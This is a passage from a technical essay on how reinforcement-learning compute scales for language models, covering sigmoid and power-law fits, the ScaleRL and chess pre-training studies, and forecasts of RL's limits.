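A shallow slope hardly matters while RL is a small part of the training bill. In Ord's illustration, o1's RL brings total training compute to 1.01 times that of pre-training alone, and o3's brings it to 1.1 times. Ten times as much RL therefore raises the total by only 9%. In general, if RL already takes r times as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by

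(1 + 10r) / (1 + r)

| RL compute relative to pre-training, before the increase | Growth in total training compute |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times |
| Equal | 5.5 times |
| Ten times as much | 9.2 times |

At the slope of the o1 chart, each of these increases buys about 16 points, as long as the line stays straight.

Ord thought that xAI had reached the third row by July 2025, because a chart in its Grok 4 launch video showed RL and pre-training compute at about the same size. The chart had no numbers. He estimated that the industry had already increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. From that point, another millionfold increase would multiply the total by about 500,000, which he rounded to a million. For Grok 4, that would mean replacing each of its 200,000 GPUs with five datacenters the size of the one that trained it,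 and using five years of the world's electricity. He concluded that increasing RL compute could not feasibly deliver even one more jump as large as those between the early GPT models.

The table's arithmetic is sound, but outsiders don't know which row applies to a given company. Epoch AI puts the RL for DeepSeek-R1 at about 20% of the cost of pre-training, which would leave room for a fivefold increase before the two were equal. Wolfe quotes an estimate of 3.75% for R1-Zero, which would leave room for a 27-fold increase. The share was below 1% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, although that model first learned from worked examples written by other reasoning models.

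RL compute can keep growing after RL spending catches up, though at a lower rate. Before Ord wrote, Epoch AI predicted that RL compute could grow tenfold every few months until it caught up with total training compute, perhaps within a year, and would then grow at the same rate as the total, about fourfold a year. At o1's slope, a fourfold increase adds about 10 points, so scores on such a test would keep rising, but more slowly.

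These calculations all assume a fixed training recipe. A better recipe reaches the same score with less compute, as better algorithms do in pre-training. RL may also be worth the compute for skills that models don't learn from ordinary text. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion argued that developers might therefore spend 70% of their compute on RL, even if 5% would be the best share for skills that models can learn in either stage.

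### The forecast in late 2026

In the original essay, Ord expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5, from ten times as much RL, and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". The November 2025 version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, allowed for a further 10- or 100-fold increase. Ord also softened his closing warning, from saying that companies may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence to saying that they may be losing it. He had admitted in the LessWrong discussion that the original sentence came across more strongly than he intended. He did expect progress to slow, but his main claim was that growth in compute would contribute less to progress.

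Developers kept increasing RL compute. In January, Kourabi and Patel (2026) reported in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that major capability gains were coming from more RL compute and that the laboratories were concentrating on scaling it. In June, Microsoft AI (2026) described MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model whose RL system was built for "sustained log-linear climbs" over many thousands of steps. Such a climb is compatible with Ord's premises, since he too assumed equal gains from equal multiples of compute. It is evidence only against the idea that RL runs must flatten early.

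Outsiders can't easily check whether ten times the RL compute is still worth about three times the inference compute, because leading laboratories often keep their training curves confidential. Ord's broader forecast has done badly. He believed that pre-training had stalled and that RL was near its limit, which left longer reasoning as the main way to use more compute. But OpenAI's pre-training loss has been falling much faster since early 2026, and models have continued to improve quickly. The millionfold figure was an estimate of the increase in RL compute needed for RL alone to deliver a whole generation of progress. RL has not had to do that, because pre-training has improved at the same time.

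## Saturating curves and the ceiling of a training run

Ord interpreted the straight lines on OpenAI's charts as the middle of longer S-shaped curves. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), based on work done largely at Meta, fitted such curves to RL runs and used them to forecast where each run would level off.

### The sigmoid law

Their formula for the score R after an amount of RL compute C is

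R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

- R₀ is the score at the start of RL.
- A is the ceiling, the score that the curve approaches as compute grows without bound.
- Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, A − R₀.
- B is the steepness of the curve. A larger B means that the score climbs from near R₀ to near A over a narrower range of compute.

Suppose R₀ is 0.2, A is 0.6, B is 1 and Cmid is 1,000 GPU-hours.

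| GPU-hours | Calculation | Score | Gain from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 + 0.4/11 | 0.236 | – |
| 1,000 | 0.2 + 0.4/2 | 0.400 | 0.164 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 + 0.4/1.1 | 0.564 | 0.164 |
| 100,000 | 0.2 + 0.4/1.01 | 0.596 | 0.032 |

The first two tenfold increases in compute each add 16 points. Between 100 and 10,000 hours, the curve stays within about 2 points of a straight line on a logarithmic axis, so a researcher who stopped there could reasonably report a log-linear law and forecast 0.727 for 100,000 hours. The curve's value at 100,000 hours is 0.596, and any further compute would add less than half a point.

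The steepness B determines how long the apparently straight part lasts. Going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes 81^(1/B) times as much compute, which is 81 times when B is 1 and 9 times when B is 2.

Once C is much larger than Cmid, the remaining gap to the ceiling is approximately

A − R ≈ (A − R₀) × (Cmid / C)^B

This is a power law in which the ceiling plays the role of irreducible loss in the Chinchilla formula, but the exponents are very different. Ten times the compute removes about a third of Chinchilla's reducible loss, compared with 98% of the gap to the ceiling when B is 1.7, the value for the longest run in the study. Loss and accuracy are different measures, but on this formula an RL run gets close to its ceiling quickly.

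### How well early fits predicted later results

The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most runs took an 8-billion-parameter model that had already had some supervised fine-tuning on worked examples and trained it on about 53,000 mathematics problems. Khatri and colleagues held back 1,000 of the problems and had the model attempt each of them 16 times after every 100 updates. They fitted the curve to the resulting pass rates, leaving out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when scores rise fast and often don't follow the curve.

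"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" first changed one design choice at a time in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. It combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The longest ScaleRL run took 100,000 GPU-hours and 7,400 updates.

In the 16,000-hour runs, curves fitted to the first 8,000 hours closely matched the later results. For the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours also closely matched the second half, and gave a ceiling of 0.645. Three repeats of one ScaleRL run had ceilings within 0.015 of each other, so the researchers treat differences between ceilings of less than 0.02 as noise.

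But these forecasts were easier than they sound, because each began after the run had made most of its gain. The fitted constants for the longest run are A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and Cmid = 10,909. According to the formula, that run had made 93% of its total gain after 50,000 hours and 98% after 100,000, so the forecast covered at most 3 points of further improvement. The standard ScaleRL run had made about 90% of its gain by 8,000 hours. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, a fit to the first 16,000 hours was used to forecast up to 45,000, and that run had also made about 90% of its gain when the forecast began. These results are good evidence that a stable run keeps following its curve after the bend, but much weaker evidence that a fit made before the bend can find the ceiling.

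### Which choices moved the ceiling

Several changes to ScaleRL raised the fitted ceiling by more than the error margin:

| Run | Ceiling A | Steepness B | Cmid (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

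Larger batches and longer answers both quadrupled Cmid, so they look worse than the standard recipe in a short run and overtake it only later. Someone choosing by early results would therefore have chosen the standard recipe, which has the lower ceiling.

In the earlier short runs, the largest reported increase in the fitted ceiling, from 0.52 to 0.61, came from using 32-bit precision in the model's final layer. This reduces the mismatch between the software that generates rollouts and the software that updates the model, which compute slightly different token probabilities. Switching from *DAPO*'s training objective to an alternative called CISPO also raised the ceiling by a large margin. *DAPO*'s objective ignores tokens whose probability has already moved past the clipping limit, whereas CISPO keeps every token and only caps its weight. With *DAPO*'s objective, increasing the upper clipping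 limit raised the ceiling up to a point and then lowered it. Permanently removing problems once the model solved them at least 90% of the time also raised the ceiling.

Other choices mainly affected efficiency. Three ways of normalising the advantages gave similar results. PipelineRL keeps generating rollouts while the model trains and sends each new version of the model to the generators immediately. This cuts idle time, so the run reaches about the same ceiling with less compute. Khatri and colleagues list this kind of choice under efficiency in their abstract, but in an appendix they describe it as one of the few that move the ceiling.

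A design choice's effect on the ceiling depends on the rest of the recipe. In the longer runs, undoing any single choice in the full ScaleRL recipe left the ceiling within the error margin. Returning to *DAPO*'s objective mostly reduced the steepness, from 2.01 to 1.77 when all runs shared one ceiling. Even the precision fix made little difference to the smaller model, although it still helped Llama 4 Scout.

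Instability may explain part of this. The original baseline broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of its rollouts were hitting the token limit before finishing. A low ceiling fitted to such a run may reflect the coming breakdown more than a limit on what the model could learn.

### A power law in the error rate

A second large study used a formula with no ceiling below 100%. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. They measured "test loss", by which they mean the error rate, 1 minus the pass rate, rather than the loss in predicting tokens. For a model with N parameters, they found

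log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N)

Here L is the error rate and E(N) sets the starting level. Ten times the compute multiplies the error rate by 10^−k, so k measures how efficiently the model learns. It rises with model size but saturates:

k(N) = Kmax / (1 + N₀/N)

For the base models, one fit gave a Kmax of 0.135 and an N₀ of 13.1 billion parameters, the size at which k reaches half its maximum. These constants give the following efficiencies:

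| Parameters | k | Cut in error rate from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.005 | 1% |
| 7 billion | 0.047 | 10% |
| 32 billion | 0.096 | 20% |
| 72 billion | 0.114 | 23% |
| Unlimited | 0.135 | 27% |

The benefit of a larger model saturates here, but this doesn't put a ceiling on the score. Even at Kmax, the error rate keeps falling by 27% with every tenfold increase in compute. Tan and colleagues closely predicted the 72-billion-parameter model's results from those of the smaller models, but they tested nothing larger, so the last row is an extrapolation. Fitting only the smaller models gives a Kmax of 0.152. The formula also fits Llama 3 models, with a Kmax of 0.089, so the limit differs between model families.

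Over a limited range, a power law in the error rate and a sigmoid in the score can be nearly the same curve, even though the power law eventually takes the score to 100% and the sigmoid stops at A. In the worked example, the first two tenfold increases cut the error rate from 0.764 to 0.600 and then to 0.436, or by 21% and 27%. These cuts are similar to those for a 72-billion-parameter model in the table. Only the third tenfold increase, which cuts the error rate by 7%, shows that the power law has failed.

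In an appendix, Tan and colleagues connect the two formulas directly. They fit an S-shaped law to the same runs, with the number of training problems D in place of compute:

L = F + λ / (1 + (D/D₀)^β)

F is the error rate that remains after unlimited training, and in their version it falls as models get larger. This is the sigmoid law upside down, with F equal to 1 − A, λ equal to A − R₀, and D₀ and β in the roles of Cmid and B. At its midpoint, the slope on logarithmic axes is

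k = (β/2) / (1 + 2F/λ)

For the worked example, this is 0.5/(1 + 2 × 0.4/0.4), or 0.167. The equation also suggests why larger models learn more efficiently and why that advantage saturates. As F shrinks relative to λ, k rises toward β/2 but can't pass it. Both formulas fit the training runs with an R² (the share of variation a fit explains) above 0.99, although only one has a ceiling below 100%.

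### Scaling laws in games

RL researchers had already faced the problem of choosing a measure in their work on games. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the strength of game-playing agents in Elo, the rating system used in chess. A player rated d points above an opponent has odds of 10^(d/400) to 1 of winning. Elo rose predictably with training compute, and this relationship changed predictably with the size of the game.

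Single-player games usually have no opponent to rate an agent against, so researchers report its average points per episode. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton and colleagues (2023) found that this average doesn't rise smoothly, because each game's designers choose how to award points. They replaced it with intrinsic performance, the least training compute needed to reach a given score. If an agent doubles its points by learning one trick, its intrinsic performance rises only by the extra compute needed to learn it.

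Intrinsic performance followed a power law in model size and in the amount of play. It can't forecast the score a compute budget will produce, because it is itself an amount of compute. For the most efficient possible run, it equals, by definition, the compute spent. It is useful for deciding how to divide a budget between a larger model and more play. Tan and colleagues looked for an equivalent measure for large language models and did not find one.

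In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied Elo ratings to two single-player games, the shooter Starpilot and the survival game Craftax. Two agents play the same levels separately, and the one with more points on a level wins it. Elo rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, by 241 points per tenfold increase in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. In Craftax, an agent with ten times the compute therefore beats its opponent on about 78% of levels.

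Scaling laws fitted to runs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ FLOP predicted Elo at 10¹⁸ FLOP with an error of about 6 percentage points in win rate. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, both agents fell about 80 Elo points short of the forecast, an error of 11 percentage points in win rate. The shortfall could mean the curve is starting to bend, but results at one budget are too few to tell. Log-linear fits to average points scored did worse in both games, and in Craftax the line did not fit even the runs used to draw it.

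Agents in Craftax first learned to fight enemies, then largely stopped as they learned to enter a dungeon, which gave more reward. During this change, a smaller model did better than a larger one at 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, although the larger one was ahead at both 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues doubt that a single law covers every RL environment.

A log-linear rise in Elo and a saturating score can describe the same progress. If Elo rises by 224 points per tenfold increase in compute C, the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow as C^(224/400), or C^0.56. The win rate against that opponent then follows the sigmoid law exactly, with R₀ = 0, A = 1 and B = 0.56. The win rate levels off because the opponent has become too weak for further improvement to show.

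The worked example can take several shapes in the same way:

| GPU-hours | Score | Error rate | Gain so far divided by gain remaining | Intrinsic performance (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.236 | 0.764 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.564 | 0.436 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.596 | 0.404 | 100 | 100,000 |

The last column assumes that no other run reaches these scores with less compute. The score follows an S-shaped curve, while the last two columns follow power laws throughout. For someone who needs correct answers, the score is the relevant measure, and the final tenfold increase in compute raises it by 3 points. The last column may be more useful for comparing the efficiency of two training methods.

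### What a ceiling belongs to

The fitted ceiling, A, depends on everything the researchers held constant, including the recipe and the starting model. Larger batches and longer answers raised A for the same model and problems. Under the same recipe, Llama 4 Scout reached a higher ceiling than the smaller model and passed that model's score with a sixth of the RL compute. Pre-training also matters, and Shen and colleagues fit a joint law for pre-training and RL.

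ScaleRL's ceilings lie between 0.58 and 0.71, so the 100% limit on the score did not cause them. On AIME, scores are already close to 100%, so this limit could make them plateau even if RL were still improving the model.

The set of training problems imposes its own limit, and so does the way a run uses them. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, spent about 120,000 GPU-hours on how best to divide a budget of rollouts:

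total rollouts = problems per batch × rollouts per problem × number of updates

With 32 problems per batch, runs with few rollouts per problem improved quickly and flattened early, while runs with more rollouts improved for longer and overtook them. The best number of rollouts per problem therefore rose with the budget. On 6,000 problems that the model initially solved 30% to 60% of the time, it stopped rising at 512, and even 2,048 did no better. With only 500 of these problems, the best number was 256, and 512 led to overfitting, in which a model does better on its training problems and worse on new ones.

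They attribute much of the benefit of extra rollouts to reduced interference between problems. An update that helps with one problem can hurt another, so by the end of training the model almost never solved some problems that it could often solve at the start. More rollouts per problem spread the improvement more evenly. On much harder problems, the best number of rollouts per problem was lower, because extra rollouts often went to problems that the model never solved.

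Batch size may explain why ScaleRL seems to contradict this. Varying the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 hardly changed its curves, but Khatri and colleagues kept the total batch the same size, so more rollouts per problem meant fewer problems. In the *IsoCompute Playbook* runs with 32 problems per batch, more rollouts also meant a larger batch, and larger batches raised the ceiling in ScaleRL too.

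A small problem set can be reused many times with little loss. When Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of training the same, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a subset repeated 25 times did about as well as one that saw each problem only once. At 100 repetitions, the model clearly overfitted.

The curve depends on the test as well as the training problems. In ScaleRL runs with smaller batches, scores stopped improving on outside benchmarks while they were still rising on problems held out from the training set. Training one model on mathematics and code together gave a separate curve for each, with similar ceilings (0.595 and 0.615) but very different steepness (2.05 and 1.09).

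### Why a ceiling is hard to identify early

Early in a run, when C is far below Cmid, the sigmoid law is approximately

R ≈ R₀ + (A − R₀) × (C / Cmid)^B

Early scores depend only on B and the ratio (A − R₀)/Cmid^B, so a curve with a low ceiling and an early midpoint can produce the same early scores as one with a high ceiling and a late midpoint. The next table compares the worked example with a second curve that also starts at 0.2 but has a ceiling of 1, a steepness of 0.845 and a midpoint of 3,670 GPU-hours.

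| GPU-hours | Ceiling of 0.6 | Ceiling of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| 316 | 0.296 | 0.290 |
| 1,000 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 10,000 | 0.564 | 0.760 |
| 100,000 | 0.596 | 0.954 |

Up to 1,000 hours the curves differ by less than one point, a gap that ordinary noise between evaluations could easily hide. At 100,000 hours they are 36 points apart. The first run has made half of its total gain by 1,000 hours, so the curves remain hard to tell apart well beyond the start of training.

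Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found something similar at Berkeley. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, they trained one copy of Qwen3-14B on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both a sigmoid and a log-linear law to the first 200 updates of each run. Both laws had an average R² above 0.99, and their curves were often almost indistinguishable. They then continued the runs to 350 updates, nearly twice the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the log-linear line, while the mixed run flattened and the line increasingly overestimated its scores. Predictions were also less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics.

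*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* also explains why both laws fit so well. In a simplified model of RL, training raises the probability that the model picks a valid strategy for a problem. A sigmoid and a logarithmic curve both match this rise with errors below 1% over any stretch where the probability changes by up to 30 percentage points. A good fit over such a stretch is therefore weak evidence for either law.

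The choice of formula can determine the estimated ceiling even late in a run. Khatri and colleagues also fitted a power law with a ceiling to the first 50,000 hours of their longest run. The estimated ceiling was 1.0 when the fit began at 1,500 hours and 0.74 when it began at 5,000. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times, close to where the run levelled off.

The sigmoid was clearly the better choice for that run, but part of its stability comes from its shape. On a logarithmic axis, the upper half of the curve mirrors the lower half, so the early rise and the position of the midpoint together determine the ceiling. If another recipe improved quickly at first and then slowly for a long time, the formula would put its ceiling too low. The fitting procedure also considered only ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80, which suited these runs but meant it could not have found a ceiling above 0.80.

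The long, straight rise in OpenAI's o3 chart is hard to fit with a single curve like ScaleRL's. A sigmoid that runs from 0 to 100% would need a B of about 0.33 to spread that rise over a 10,000-fold range of compute, whereas the ScaleRL runs have values between 1.1 and 2.4. At the standard ScaleRL value of 1.92, a run goes from 10% to 90% of its total gain within about a tenfold range. OpenAI's recipe may have a much shallower curve. But the chart joins the training of two models, and changes to the model, the problems or the recipe may have raised the ceiling. In that case, progress from one model to the next could stay log-linear even if every run flattened.

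## How pre-training changes the return to reinforcement learning

Each ScaleRL curve starts from one fixed model, so it can't show how much more a better base model would have gained from the same RL. Measuring that requires running RL on many base models that differ only in their pre-training. Shen and colleagues did this with chess and found that better pre-training raises the score after RL and makes the score rise faster.

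### The chess experiments

Outsiders rarely know what text a large language model was trained on, and repeating its pre-training dozens of times would cost too much. Chess avoids both problems because human games are plentiful and easy to filter, and small models play reasonably well. A program can also check every move.

Shen and colleagues pre-trained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on chess games played online in 2022. They encoded each move as four tokens (the piece, its starting square, its destination and a marker for special cases such as check), using a vocabulary of 81 tokens.

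Supervised fine-tuning then taught the models to reason, without words, before moving. Each training example listed several possible continuations of a puzzle, proposed by a 200-million-parameter chess model, followed by the best one. During RL, the model attempted each puzzle 8 times and earned a reward of 1 only if every move in the solution was right. Because RL takes a lot of compute, the researchers ran it from 36 pre-trained checkpoints at just four sizes: 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters.

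### What pre-training loss predicts

Most of the runs ended before their scores levelled off. Shen and colleagues therefore replaced the sigmoid law with its straight-line approximation around one point:

R(C) = Rref + B × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ Cref)

Rref is the score at a reference amount of RL compute, Cref, which they set at 10²⁰ FLOP. B is the gain in score from each tenfold increase in RL compute, so it is a slope, unlike the B in ScaleRL's formula. They fitted both constants on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, where few models were close to the maximum score.

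Pre-training loss predicted Rref very well. The rank correlation between lower loss and a higher score was 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of RL and 0.99 at 10²⁰. Their fitted curves give these scores:

| Pre-training loss | Score before RL | Score after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 6% | 14% | 8 |
| 0.50 | 10% | 24% | 14 |
| 0.45 | 17% | 43% | 26 |

The curve for scores before RL fits less closely, so the gains are approximate. Even so, the same RL compute adds about three times as many points at the lowest loss as at the highest.

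The slope B rose with the logarithm of the number of pre-training tokens, with a correlation of 0.84. A tenfold increase in tokens raised B by 1.6 to 1.9 points, depending on which model size the researchers left out of the fit. A tenfold increase in parameters raised it by 0.4 to 1.4 points.

The slope also depends on where a run is on its S-shaped curve. In the notation of the sigmoid law,

slope = steepness × 2.303 × (R − R₀) × (A − R) / (A − R₀)

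The slope of a model's score during reinforcement learning is small near the starting score R₀ and near the ceiling A, and largest halfway between them. On the easiest puzzles, the best pre-trained models had low slopes because they had little left to gain.

Pre-training seems to raise the ceiling too. Only the 20-million-parameter runs were long enough to fit a full sigmoid. Their ten estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% and were generally higher for models with a lower pre-training loss.

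### Dividing compute between the stages

Each token in a rollout takes about 10 floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter: 2 to generate it, 2 to run the reference copy of the model and 6 to update the parameters. Each pre-training token takes 6. Shen and colleagues measured both stages in FLOP so they could find the split that gave the best score for each total compute budget. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL rose from 5% of compute at small budgets to 32% at large ones.

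RL is a poor use of compute early on because a weak model rarely earns a reward. Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026), in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, describe this with a task that requires every step to be right. With 12 steps, raising the chance of getting each step right from 0.5 to 0.7 makes rewards about 57 times as common. Once rewards are common, further pre-training brings diminishing returns and RL becomes the better use of compute.

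The chess law gives a similar trend when model size can also vary. RL's best share of compute is about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model first becomes the best choice, and about 28% where a 680-million-parameter model does. If a budget grew a hundredfold while RL's share rose from 20% to 28%, RL compute would grow 140-fold, but pre-training compute would still grow 90-fold. Splits close to the best one give nearly the same predicted score. The shares would be different if measured in GPU-hours, because the same number of operations can take much longer in one stage than in the other.

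RL's best share of the total compute budget may not keep rising as budgets grow. In Patel and colleagues' model, which uses very simple one-layer networks, the share first rises and then falls. Longer supervised fine-tuning lowers the error that RL eventually reaches in this model, so at large budgets more of the compute should go to fine-tuning. The chess experiments couldn't have detected this effect because every run used the same fine-tuning recipe. However, Patel and colleagues' networks are too simple to predict the best split for a real model.

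### Why one attempt improved more than sixteen

These results all concern pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. RL did much less to raise pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 sampled answers is correct. In the 20-million-parameter model, pass@16 rose sharply at first and then slowly. In larger models it stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell, so using the same compute for more pre-training often raised it more. The scores in Hugging Face's *Chess SFT Models* show the effect of pre-training before any RL. For the 680-million-parameter model, increasing pre-training from 1.6 billion to 48 billion tokens raised what appears to be pass@1 from 28.8% to 43.4%, and what appears to be pass@16 from 68.0% to 81.4%.

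One explanation would be that RL only exaggerates the preferences a model already has. It would raise every move's probability to the same power, then rescale the results to sum to 1. With a power of 2, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The order of the moves would never change, so if the most likely move was wrong before RL, it would still be the most likely move afterward.

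Shen and colleagues tested this on a 50-million-parameter model. After 750 updates the best-fitting power was 1.35, so RL had sharpened the model's choices on average. But applying that power to the fine-tuned model removed only 17% of the difference between it and the RL-trained model. The rest of the change varied from position to position.

On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often moved a correct move into the top three from a probability below 5%, but also more often raised the probability of a wrong move while the correct one stayed outside the top three. In one of the hardest puzzles, the pre-trained model gave about 95% probability to a wrong move and almost none to the correct one. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves. RL then made the correct move the most likely,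 though a different wrong move also kept substantial probability.

Shen and colleagues attribute the flat pass@16 to this mixture of better and worse changes. The 5% threshold also matters, because a move with a 5% probability appears at least once in 16 samples 56% of the time. RL can therefore make such a move the model's first choice while adding much less to pass@16. This means repeated sampling could often find "nearly absent" moves, at least on puzzles that need only one or two moves.

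The reasoning covered more alternatives at each point but became hardly any deeper. Written reasoning can also be a poor guide to how a model chooses. In another chess study, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), RL improved move quality overall. But when fine-tuning had taught the model to predict the best move directly, RL produced reasoning that was inconsistent with the move the model chose. Fine-tuning on sequences of several moves avoided this with little loss in performance.

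### The effect of fine-tuning first

Pass@16 may have stayed flat partly because every chess run included fine-tuning before RL. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter language model and applied RL to checkpoints from throughout its pre-training, with and without supervised fine-tuning first. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, applying RL directly to a base model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When RL followed fine-tuning, pass@1 still rose but pass@32 fell slightly.

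Bansal and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, leaving RL to refine them. Fine-tuning produced a large gain in pass@32 before RL began. From about 10 billion pre-training tokens onward, final pass@32 scores were similar whether RL followed fine-tuning or was applied directly to the base model. Whether RL seems to widen a model's abilities therefore depends partly on the starting model. Some of the gain from direct RL may also come from learning the answer format, since the base models needed eight worked examples in the prompt and the trained models needed none.

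RL also helped after only 4 billion tokens of pre-training, raising pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%. However, some runs that started from checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens did not improve.

### What the base model needs to have seen

The number of tokens is a crude measure of preparation because it doesn't measure their content. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled that content exactly by training models with 100 million parameters on computer-generated arithmetic problems, told as stories about a zoo, a school or a film festival. They set the difficulty by the number of operations and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

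Pre-training covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. With 128 attempts, the base model solved nearly all of these, some problems with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. Zhang and colleagues then ran RL on problems of different difficulty:

- On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whatever problems it trained on.
- RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 both on those and on the harder ones, by up to 42 points.
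- RL on problems with 17 to 20 operations made little progress, because the model almost never earned a reward.

RL therefore added ability when pre-training had left room for improvement and the training problems were just beyond what the model could do reliably. This fits with GRPO, under which a model learns only from questions it gets right in some attempts and wrong in others.

The base model also needed some basic knowledge of the setting. In a second experiment, pre-training included zoo problems with up to 20 operations, but school problems with only two. RL then used both settings at every difficulty. When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of pre-training, RL failed to carry the longer reasoning over to them. At 1%, it succeeded even on 20-operation problems, with gains in pass@128 of up to 60 points. The 1% share was still about 100 million tokens, in a corpus devoted entirely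 to this kind of arithmetic. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* (2026), a mathematical analysis, reaches the compatible conclusion that varied, balanced pre-training data can build abilities that stay hidden until post-training activates them.

Bansal and colleagues found that the content of the pre-training data mattered more than model size for the gain from RL in their language models too. Adding 10 billion tokens heavy in mathematics and reasoning to pre-training substantially increased that gain on MATH, a set of competition problems. Quadrupling the number of parameters raised the base model's score but did not increase the gain from RL.

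The slope formula is consistent with two results that seem to contradict each other. In the chess study, more pre-training made RL more productive. Zhang and colleagues varied how much of pre-training consisted of its hardest problems. RL's gain on problems with 15 to 20 operations was largest, at over 22 points, when that share was 20%, and it shrank when pre-training covered them more fully. Under the formula, pre-training first brings a task within reach, which makes RL's curve steeper, and later leaves RL less to gain. The chess models were mostly in the first phase on puzzles of intermediate difficulty and had entered the second on the easiest ones.

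Zhang and colleagues also tested mid-training, an intermediate stage that keeps the pre-training objective but uses data close to the RL tasks. They split a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and RL. Problems with 11 to 14 operations made up most of the mid-training and all of the added difficulty. Giving RL 20% of the compute produced the best pass@1 on problems of that length, while giving it 80% produced the best pass@1 on longer ones. With larger budgets, RL alone gave the highest pass@128 on the longest problems. So the best split depends on the task, the measure and the budget. Rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers raised pass@1 on the longer problems by 4 to 5 points.

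### How far small models can stand for large ones

Shen and colleagues checked their chess results on text by pre-training a language model with 1 billion parameters, mostly on mathematical text. They took 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens, fine-tuned each one and ran RL on mathematics problems. Again, lower pre-training loss predicted a higher score after RL, and the slope rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the token count. This is good evidence that the pattern isn't specific to chess. But they used only one model size, so the loss always fell as the token count rose, and the check can't show whether the lower loss or the extra tokens make RL faster.

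The numbers are less likely to carry over. The penalty for finite data shrinks with an exponent of 0.68 in chess and 0.37 in the corrected Chinchilla fit for text, which changes how much extra pre-training helps. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng and colleagues also found that the point where extra rollouts per problem stop helping depends on the base model's capacity.

The small scale of the chess experiments also limits how far their results can be extrapolated. The largest pre-training budget was about 1/9,000 of Gopher's. Shen and colleagues left out all runs of one model size at a time and predicted them from the others. The typical error was 1.3 to 1.7 points for the three smaller sizes and 4.8 points for the 680-million-parameter model, which is only about three times as large as the next largest. Predictions for models a hundred times larger could be much further off.

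Extending the law to much more RL compute is worse because its RL part has no limit, and every further tenfold increase in RL compute adds another B. The pre-training part is limited by the irreducible loss of 0.412, at which the fitted curve gives a score of about 68% with 10²⁰ FLOP of RL. Shen and colleagues warn that the law is a local approximation and not evidence of unlimited improvement.

The earlier sigmoid with a ceiling of 0.6 shows what goes wrong. At its midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours, the score is 0.4 and the slope formula gives 2.303 × 0.2 × 0.2 / 0.4, or 0.23 per tenfold increase in GPU-hours.

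| GPU-hours | Sigmoid law | Local log-linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 60% | 86% |
| 1,000,000 | 60% | 109% |

A score of 109% is impossible, but the line had already passed the true ceiling at about 7,400 GPU-hours, where its forecast still looked reasonable.

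## What the leading laboratories' figures show

Shen and colleagues could compare pre-training and RL because they trained every model themselves. Outsiders have much less data on the models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, but in late 2026 each company published a curve of its pre-training loss. Comparing these curves with test results for the finished models shows that some of the largest gains of 2024 and 2025 came after pre-training.

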